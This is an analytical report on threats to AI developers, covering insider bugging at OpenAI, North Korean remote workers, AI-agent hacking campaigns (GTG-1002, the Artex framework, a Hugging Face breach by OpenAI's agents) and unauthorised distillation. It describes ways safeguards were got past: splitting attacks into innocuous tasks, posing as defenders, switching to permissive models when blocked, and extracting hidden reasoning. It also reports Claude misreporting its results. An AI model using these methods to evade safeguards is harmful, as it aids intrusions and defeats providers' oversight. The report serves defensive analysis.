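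In October prosecutors described Alfozan's contacts with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The two exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026, and the royal urged him to come home and join a new AI initiative. Alfozan agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh with his family. The messages document an attempt to hire him, which is legal. The filing does not allege that the royal told him to plant the recorder or steal anything, according to UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince*.

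In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. He had apparently sorted them by date, made AI transcripts of some and uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential partnership document, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, put the recordings at more than 160 hours and said he had also been in contact with the Saudi communications minister.

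Alfozan's lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. Three days before that filing, they argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors answered that their investigation was incomplete. If the recordings are what prosecutors claim, they are strong evidence of eavesdropping but much weaker evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia, because nobody has publicly shown that anyone there received them.

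Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, set Alfozan's trial for 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). On 24 November a magistrate judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing was expected on 3 December.

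### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea sends programmers abroad, mainly to China and Russia, to take remote jobs at foreign companies and pass most of their wages to the regime. A worker applies under the name of a real American, often with stolen identity documents. He builds a matching online profile, and may alter his photograph with AI or have someone else do the video interview. The employer mails a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper installs software that lets the worker control it from overseas while appearing to log in from an American home. The helper keeps the laptop running alongside dozens of others, an arrangement known as a laptop farm.

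One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. According to US prosecutors, her scheme used 68 stolen identities, placed workers at 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. In December 2024, prosecutors charged 14 North Koreans over a scheme that allegedly earned at least $88 million in about six years. Some of the workers allegedly threatened to publish employers' source code unless they were paid.

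Among the companies in the public cases, the closest to an AI developer is a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. It appears in an indictment, announced by US prosecutors in Massachusetts in June 2025, that concerns workers at more than 100 companies. The indictment alleges that someone overseas opened the contractor's files, including export-controlled technical data. Prosecutors have not publicly identified a developer of leading AI models as a victim in any of these cases, but they usually withhold victims' names.

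The security-training company KnowBe4 published an account of hiring a North Korean remote worker in 2024. He passed four video interviews, and a background check found nothing wrong because he was using a real person's identity. KnowBe4 detected him only when his new laptop began loading malicious software, and the company isolated the machine within about half an hour.

AI has made the deception easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using Claude to prepare for interviews and then to do the technical work, which some could not have done alone. Most want a salary, so an AI developer that hired one might lose no secrets at first. But the worker would have a genuine account, and his government could later tell him to copy whatever he could access with it.

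### Which controls would have worked

Vetting at hiring is most useful against placed workers. An employer can meet each new engineer in person, compare their face with their identity document and hand over the laptop at an office. This would not have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying. Later checks for undisclosed outside jobs might have, since he was pitching Zhisuan to investors while still employed by Google.

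Restricting each employee's access limits what an insider can take, whatever the motive. This is harder to do with engineers like Ding, who probably needed some of the documents for their work. A newer difficulty is that insiders can use AI to search a company's documents, just as intruders can. In the OpenAI case, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI tool which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, The Indian Express reported. Developers can restrict such a tool to the documents each employee may open, and log the questions employees ask. Prosecutors are now using Alfozan's questions as evidence.

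Requiring two people to approve an action suits model weights well. Few employees ever need to copy a complete model, so a second approval takes little time and would stop a lone insider. It fails if the second person approves without looking, or if a stolen token is enough to carry out the action, as at LiteLLM. A company also can't require two approvals for reading a design document or listening to a meeting.

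Monitoring for unusual copying works better for weights than for documents, because weights are so large. Ding took about 2,000 pages in a year, or roughly 40 a week, which is easy to miss in an engineer's normal traffic. To catch someone like Ding, a company has to examine what leaves the laptop, including text pasted into a notes application and files sent to personal cloud accounts. It can also compare badge records with login locations, which might have revealed that Ding's badge was in use in California while he was in China. That comparison fails against a laptop farm, where remote-control software on the machine is a better clue.

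Only a physical search was likely to find Alfozan's alleged recorder. Prosecutors said he had modified it so that no data passed between it and the television. It therefore probably used the USB port only for power, and monitoring OpenAI's network would not have revealed it. OpenAI found it quickly, in a routine check about two days after he allegedly planted it, according to Antena 3. But if he recorded meetings throughout September, earlier checks either failed to catch him or did not happen. Insider-risk teams may need to search rooms just before the most sensitive meetings and keep phones out, since a phone can record just as well.

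### Suspicion by nationality

The North Korean cases are a strong argument against distrusting engineers from certain countries. The workers present themselves as Americans and rely on American helpers like Chapman, so a company that screened out foreigners would still let them through. The cases of Alfozan and Ding might lead an employer to such distrust, because officials emphasised that Alfozan was a Saudi national and prosecutors stressed Ding's links to China.

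There is also some evidence that suspicion falls unevenly across ethnic groups. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study by the lawyer Andrew Kim of Economic Espionage Act prosecutions up to 2015, found that about a fifth of defendants with Asian names were never proven guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice the share for defendants with Western names. The sample was small and Kim inferred ethnicity from names, so the gap is only suggestive. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the case go to trial, and later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*. Ding did steal secrets, though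 the espionage charge against him failed.

Nationality is very weak evidence about any one engineer, although it can matter in recruitment because foreign governments sometimes appeal to their citizens' loyalty or put pressure on relatives at home. Undisclosed jobs, unusual copying and visits to rooms that someone has no work reason to enter are better grounds for an investigation, and a company can check all its staff for them. The company also needs employees to report approaches from foreign officials, and those who expect to be treated as suspects have good reason not to.

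## Intrusions carried out largely by AI agents

People did most of the work in the intrusions described so far, although Hacktron used Claude to write its attack and Cathedral's agents searched for ways into Anthropic. Since 2025, some state-backed groups have used AI agents to carry out much of an intrusion. In these programs, a language model plans a task, runs software tools and uses the results to choose its next step. The public cases involve fast break-ins, often at many targets at once, and none is known to have led to the theft of a developer's model weights.

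### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

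The hackers had built a system that divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. They also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. The hackers wrote little malware and relied mostly on open-source tools that professional testers use.

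In one example, an operator gave Claude a target, and Claude scanned the target's systems, found a flaw, wrote an attack and checked that it would work. After the operator reviewed the findings and approved the attack, Claude broke in and began mapping the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes.

In another intrusion, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied the user accounts and picked out those with high privileges. It created a hidden account for later use and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. This took two to six hours. The operator then spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take.

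Anthropic estimated from the pace and pattern of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but the human operators made most of the important decisions. They chose the targets, approved each attack and decided when to use stolen credentials on sensitive systems. Anthropic also saw signs that the operators passed their access to other teams for longer operations.

Claude reported obtaining credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to spend time checking its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

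Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. Like OpenAI in the SweetSpecter case, it could see part of the attackers' work because they were using its product.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the server addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that companies can look for in their own networks. It named no victims and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised the lack of indicators and said defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf techniques in the report. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers had got so much reliable work out of a model that often refused or frustrated other users.

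Anthropic corrected one error in its 13 November announcement the next day, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. On the missing evidence, Anthropic says in its report only that it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Outsiders can't check its account, though the recipients may be able to.

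Anthropic's evidence is probably strongest on what the hackers asked Claude to do, because it could examine the requests. It probably knew less about the victims' networks and who employed the hackers. The report also recommends using AI for cyber defence, which Anthropic sells. But its main claim became easier to believe in 2026, when other companies saw agents doing similar work with other models.

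### A campaign that resembled Midnight Blizzard's

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported that the most extensive one involved someone using the name "JackPoterz", whose behaviour matched that of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that broke into Microsoft.

The targets were Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic staff. The hackers sent phishing messages, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts, using AI at nearly every stage, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station WDEZ. These methods don't require breaking into an office network first, so they could also work against an AI developer's employees while they travel.

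The link to Midnight Blizzard is based on similar methods, which another group could copy. This is weaker public evidence than the shared malware that connected the Axios attack to a North Korean group. Anthropic itself warned that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who was behind an operation, because criminals and activists now ran campaigns that until recently needed many skilled people. That also weakens attributions based on the quality of the work, such as the suspicion that a state was behind the XZ Utils backdoor.

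### Artex

Hackers who use Claude or ChatGPT risk leaving a record with an American company that may ban them. Artex gives them an alternative by letting them connect almost any model. A Chinese engineer published it in July 2026 as a free tool for testing an organisation's defences. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes Artex as a harness, software that surrounds a language model and lets it act. It supplies a command line, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents.

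The engineer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept circulating. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, later claimed ownership of Artex and began selling a professional version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

Some of the best evidence of how attackers use Artex comes from ten Artex systems whose databases they left open to anyone on the internet. The security company Check Point found the systems, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Operators often set a goal and then did little more than ask about progress. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the agents pursued 292 objectives and produced 400,791 messages without further instructions. They found serious flaws but earned the attacker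 nothing, and sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft. Claude had made similar mistakes a year earlier when GTG-1002 used it.

Most of the ten systems used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. Check Point saw safeguards block requests only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to a more permissive Chinese model. Attackers blocked by one provider's safeguards can therefore continue with another provider's model.

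Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used Artex, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that earlier broke into American telephone companies. Two other China-linked groups ran the campaigns that security companies have described in most detail.

The first group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, attacked customers of ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to the group. The hackers had stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's cloud applications, which already had access to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. How they stole the credentials is not publicly known.

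The agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The security firm Huntress saw activity at almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins at more than 300. An FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says the attackers gained access to more than 2,250, but that appears to be the number they tried to access.

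Storm-0940 also used agents to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. The agents made more than 151,000 attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, but none succeeded. Automatic lockouts, an ordinary protection, blocked almost 98% of this activity. The stolen ConnectWise credentials, by contrast, let the agents in without any user's password.

CrowdStrike described the second campaign, by a group it calls Vapor Panda. From 17 October the group targeted more than 200 organisations in less than two weeks, including American semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that at nine of them the hackers had gone on to actions such as installing a back door or exploring the network. The Vanguard USA reported about 140 breached targets, which may include lesser forms of access. A human operator directed the agents in Mandarin throughout.

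### The breaches at US agencies

On 24 November 2026 The New York Times reported that hackers had used Artex to breach an unclassified system serving the CIA and two other intelligence agencies. Analysts used the system to study publicly available information, such as social media posts and satellite images. Mint's summary of the article, *US spy agencies hit by cybersecurity breach*, said that nobody had established who was responsible. According to WSOC-TV's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026), an intelligence official told CNN that classified systems had not been disrupted.

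On 4 December, the Times reported that its unnamed officials were now "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China had carried out this breach and two others, at the Agriculture Department and in the FBI's national crime database. None of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible by that evening, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). It was also unclear how serious the breaches were. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusation as politically motivated disinformation.

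In an alert on 30 November, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving Artex and similar tools, some of them at federal civilian agencies. The alert did not name any victims or blame a country. President Trump had appeared to acknowledge the FBI breach in a television interview. The attribution to China still rests on unnamed officials, who have not published their evidence. Two of CNN's sources had said in November that the FBI and CIA breaches did not appear to be related, although different Chinese groups could have carried them out.

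The agencies generally keep classified systems off the internet, but the CIA system was exposed because its users needed internet access. An AI developer can isolate some research in the same way, though a model that answers the public needs some outside connection.

### Hugging Face's defenders in July 2026

Google's analysts told iTnews that they had seen no evidence of hacking with no human involved, but two intrusions in July came close. The Israeli security company Dream reported that eight AI agents had broken into a Taiwanese government network over four days with minimal human oversight. Security Arsenal's *China-Linked APT Deploys 8 Autonomous AI Agents Against Taiwan Government Network* (2026) relayed the claim from the Financial Times. Dream only suspected a link to China, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells security.

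The other victim was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, and no state was involved. Hugging Face did not know this when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, five days before OpenAI explained its part. Its defenders had to investigate without knowing who the intruder was.

The agents got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing system to run code on the company's servers, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Over a weekend, the agents then took control of a machine, collected credentials and moved to other internal clusters. They worked through many temporary environments and left a record of more than 17,000 events for the defenders to piece together.

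Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that AI helped Hugging Face detect and reconstruct the intrusion. The company found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with the site's public models and datasets. Such tampering could have spread the attack to anyone who downloaded them. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* reported that Hugging Face fixed the flaws and replaced the affected credentials.

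The investigating team first tried a leading American model through its provider's service, but the model's safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands and parts of the intruders' control software, which such safeguards are designed to detect. Hugging Face complained that these models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to Fortune (2026).

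Hugging Face's defenders switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, The Stack reported. A provider can screen every request to a model it hosts, and customers usually cannot turn the screening off. Requests to Hugging Face's own copy did not pass through a provider. GLM could still have refused because of its training, but it did the analysis. Running it in-house also meant the logs, which may have contained working credentials, did not have to leave the company.

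American providers have good reason to be cautious, because GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help by pretending to be defenders. If a provider relaxed its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be investigating an attack, the next group would make the same claim. Checking security teams in advance is safer, and Hacktron's researchers already had permission to use a less restricted Claude. A company that applies for such access only after a break-in may lose hours, so it should arrange and test the access beforehand or keep a capable model of its own.

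AI developers have an advantage in investigating these intrusions because they can use their own models, as Anthropic did when it analysed GTG-1002's activity with Claude. They should still keep the model used for an investigation, and the investigators' messages, separate from their normal systems.

### What changes for an AI developer's defenders

The most immediate change is speed. Microsoft saw one agent go in five minutes from searching GitHub for exposed credentials to taking data from an online store of passwords and keys. The couple of hours that Heather Adkins allowed for rebuilding an infected machine at Google would be too long against such an agent.

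AI agents can carry out an intrusion too quickly for people to approve every response. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to shut down a production system may take an hour. An AI developer therefore has to decide in advance which accounts and machines its security software may cut off automatically. False alarms could interrupt a training run or the service the public uses. Accounts that can copy model weights are a good place to start, since blocking one by mistake does little harm.

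Agents also let a group pursue far more targets at once. Roth argued that skilled hackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable organisations, while everyone else faced mostly crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to examine old websites, forgotten test systems and years of code history. Leading AI developers already attracted skilled attackers, so this change probably matters more for their small suppliers, such as the makers of office software or open-source packages. Roth advises removing every service, supplier connection and long-lived credential that nobody can justify keeping.

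Complex attacks also take less skill and money than before. The FBI warned that Artex lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run them on several targets at once. One of Vapor Panda's intrusions used about 1.4 billion input tokens. That would cost about $7,000 at half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate for running a model, though the group mostly used a cheap model. Some attackers pay even less, because they use stolen keys to AI services. Amazon found agents using such keys to pay for the search for more, which gives criminals another reason to attack AI developers and their customers.

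AI agents reduce the human work that hacking requires, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers using these tools were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). A developer with good basic protections should still stop most such attacks, though it will face more of them and each remaining weakness will be easier to find.

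There is much less evidence that agents can stay hidden for months. Artex sends bursts of varied requests, retries rapidly and by default does nothing to hide its behaviour. The British agency said such tools "trade stealth for speed", and its Irish counterpart recommended decoy systems because agents interact with almost everything they find. Google expects agents to become more autonomous and harder to detect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reported in November 2026 that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to appear within three to six months.

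No long, quiet intrusions by agents are known, perhaps partly because defenders have had little time to find them. Defenders find noisy attacks first, and Artex has been public only since July 2026. An intrusion that began that month and went undetected for as long as the average BRICKSTORM case would not be discovered until August 2027.

State groups may also not need a stealthy agent. Agents can break in quickly and people can then continue the operation quietly, much as GTG-1002 apparently handed its access to other teams. In one ConnectWise customer's tenant, the intruders planted credentials valid until 2028. A company that stops a fast intrusion still has to search for credentials or other means of access that the agents left behind.

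## Copying a model through its public interface

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into the developer's network. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that outsiders were distilling their models without permission. The copier never accesses the weights, so restricting or logging access to them does not stop or reveal the copying.

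### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one that learns from them is the student. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a common method in which engineers put many problems from one field to the teacher, then train the student on its answers. To build a model that repairs software, for example, they could record how the teacher fixes thousands of faulty programs and train the student to produce similar fixes. The student is usually a model that already handles language, so training it takes far less data and computing power than building the teacher did.

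Developers often distil their own models to get smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Google offers customers tools for distillation, but its terms of service forbid distilling Gemini models without permission.

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A student model learns more from this reasoning than from the answer alone, so developers hide it. Anthropic shows customers a summary. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning before it leaves the company's servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Much of the dispute in 2026 was about attempts to get the full reasoning.

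Copying a model this way also requires many accounts, because millions of questions from one account would stand out. Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, but it says Chinese companies reach them through proxy services. The services open thousands of accounts using false identities, stolen payment cards or stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. According to Just Security, one such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones to hide the pattern.

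### The campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It said the largest campaign it had ever measured was run by operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. An exchange is one request and the model's reply, so a single programming task can take dozens.

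The operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They converted the saved text into training data, mainly for programming and for long tasks that a model does on its own. At its peak the campaign produced nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, too many for a person to type but easy for a program to send. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to a second pool.

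Anthropic says the data helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It does not explain how it knows this, but it may have seen some of the work directly, because Alibaba's engineers also used Claude to develop their training systems.

An earlier count is hard to reconcile with this one. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic reported 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If both totals are right, the operators must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. The reported peak makes this possible, but Anthropic may also have recognised more of the traffic later. The September report gives a much lower number of accounts, perhaps because Anthropic counted them differently.

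Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). A Reuters report on the September findings, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026), also included no reply from the company. China's Foreign Ministry said it firmly opposed distortions of fact and smears against China, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Now Finance in *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」*.

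Anthropic also gave totals for four of the other companies. The totals cover different periods, so daily averages calculated from Anthropic's figures are easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
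| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek got realistic questions by secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that they showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. A company can also distil Claude without sending it any questions, as SenseTime did by using transcripts that intermediaries had recorded and sold.

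### OpenAI's and Google's reports

OpenAI published its own accusation on 30 September 2026. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI found similar requests from a total of over 15,000 users and said it had fully stopped the campaign by 28 July. The two-day peak averaged about four requests per user, which would have been much harder to notice than Alibaba's 850 a day.

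In one method, the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not break the encryption or enter a database. Independent researchers had found a related weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is good evidence that such methods could work. OpenAI did not say how many attempts succeeded.

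OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. It published no technical evidence for this and declined to give more information, citing security reasons, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of using much the same method on Claude, which makes the attribution more plausible, but outsiders cannot check either company's evidence.

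Google's February report describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that told Gemini to reason in the user's language. Google thought the aim was to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said it had recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning. It attributed distillation attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world, and did not single out China.

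The three companies' totals cannot be ranked because Google counted the prompts in one campaign, OpenAI counted requests that fitted a particular pattern over two days, and Anthropic counted everything it attributed to a company over weeks or months.

### What the copier gets

The copier gets a student that is better at whatever the questions covered. The copier does not get the weights, so it cannot run the original model, examine how it works or remove its safeguards. The student also does not gain abilities that the questions never brought out, and if it is too small, it may fail to learn some that they did bring out. According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards don't transfer, so the student's safety depends on its new developer.

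The quality of a copied model depends heavily on the data used to train it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found their answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, and tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data did not cover well.

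DeepSeek got a much better result in January 2025, when it used its own reasoning model, R1, to train a student model about one-twentieth the size. The student learned from some 800,000 examples prepared with R1, including full reasoning. It scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 47% for a model of the student's size that learned by trial and error without R1's examples. On graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1% and R1 scored 71.5%. DeepSeek had unrestricted access to R1, so an outsider who gets only summaries or fragments of a model's reasoning should expect weaker results.

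Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It also says a distilled model can become more capable in dangerous areas, such as biology, even when the exchanges contain little about those areas, because general reasoning carries over. Both claims are plausible, but Anthropic has not published the measurements, and it has an interest in showing that distillation does serious damage.

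Some outside evidence about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, comes from a study summarised in TecnoAndroid's Italian article *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI*. When researchers gave Kimi a small piece of Claude's hidden reasoning, Kimi's own reasoning and answers shifted clearly towards Claude's style and vocabulary. Particular passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were also up to about a million times easier to extract from Kimi than from the most similar model. These results suggest that Kimi was trained on such text, but the study measured resemblance, so it doesn't show how much ability Kimi gained. Moonshot could also have bought the text from a reseller. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 through distillation.

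### Espionage or competition

The US government treats distillation as a national matter. In an April 2026 White House memo quoted by ASIS International, science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distillation on an "industrial scale".

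China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private businesses. It also called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models themselves. That comparison has a weakness, because many Chinese models are open for anyone to download and adapt, whereas Claude's terms forbid distillation.

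Tian Feng, an expert quoted by Global Times, also called distillation common practice and said the accusations were meant to hold China back. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused. Critics can also point to a lawsuit in which music publishers accuse Anthropic of training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. Anthropic defends the training as fair use. Like Anthropic, the publishers object to someone training a model on their work without permission.

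How a copier gets its accounts partly determines whether distillation is more than a breach of contract. Using stolen cards or keys would normally be a crime, whether or not training on the model's answers is legal. But Anthropic describes Alibaba's first pool of accounts as using disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. These are ways to hide a user's identity, and are not by themselves evidence of theft.

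The public evidence does not show that the Chinese state ordered any of these campaigns. The accused are companies with an obvious commercial motive, and the advisory's title names "China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies". The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June, and Alibaba is challenging that in court, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. The listing does not identify who directed the distillation.

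Some of the data that reached Anthropic is evidence against state control. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a targeted individual, and Moonshot forwarded them to Claude. An intelligence service running the operation would be very unlikely to send such records to an American company. The state could still have approved of the companies' general aim without knowing how they pursued it.

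On this evidence, the campaigns look more like commercial copying, some of it possibly fraudulent, than state espionage. Governments may still care, since a state can use a model its companies have improved this way.

### Why it is hard to stop

Questions sent to copy a model can look like those from ordinary customers, which developers have to answer. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. In the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, Just Security reported. Anthropic traced those campaigns to particular companies by comparing internet addresses, request data and infrastructure, sometimes with help from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

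Anthropic also makes some users prove their identity, and on its newer models it stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to expose hidden reasoning. OpenAI stopped operators from replaying encrypted reasoning in another conversation. But according to TecnoAndroid, a study released on 30 September found that people could still extract reasoning from newer OpenAI models through companies that resell access. Developers therefore have to protect their models on resellers' services as well as their own.

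The American agencies recommend changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Google says its defences can already make a student model perform worse. Altering answers could work better than a ban, because a copier who does not notice will keep paying for bad training data. But an honest customer mistaken for a copier might also get worse answers without knowing why.

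### Does distillation make stealing weights less attractive?

For a company that wants a competitive product, copying a model through its public interface is probably an adequate substitute for stealing the weights. Google's analysts point out that getting a company's technology used to mean breaking into its network, which is "no longer required" for many AI services. The operators can also start again whenever the developer releases a better model, while someone who stole the weights would have to break in again. So far, the developers in these cases have mainly responded by banning accounts and publicly accusing the companies, and the risk of either is small compared with the risk of prosecution for hacking.

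Stolen weights would still be more valuable than a distilled copy, since the thief gets the whole model. The thief could study it for weaknesses and also distill it much more effectively, by seeing all its reasoning and asking unlimited questions without being monitored. A state able to steal weights might therefore want them even if its companies were already distilling the same model.

Distillation also doesn't work on a model that the copier can't query. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two advanced models that it does not offer to the general public. Safeguards can also protect public models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and a rival American developer's leading model because they thought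 those had weaker safeguards. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but it suggests that copiers look for an easier model first.

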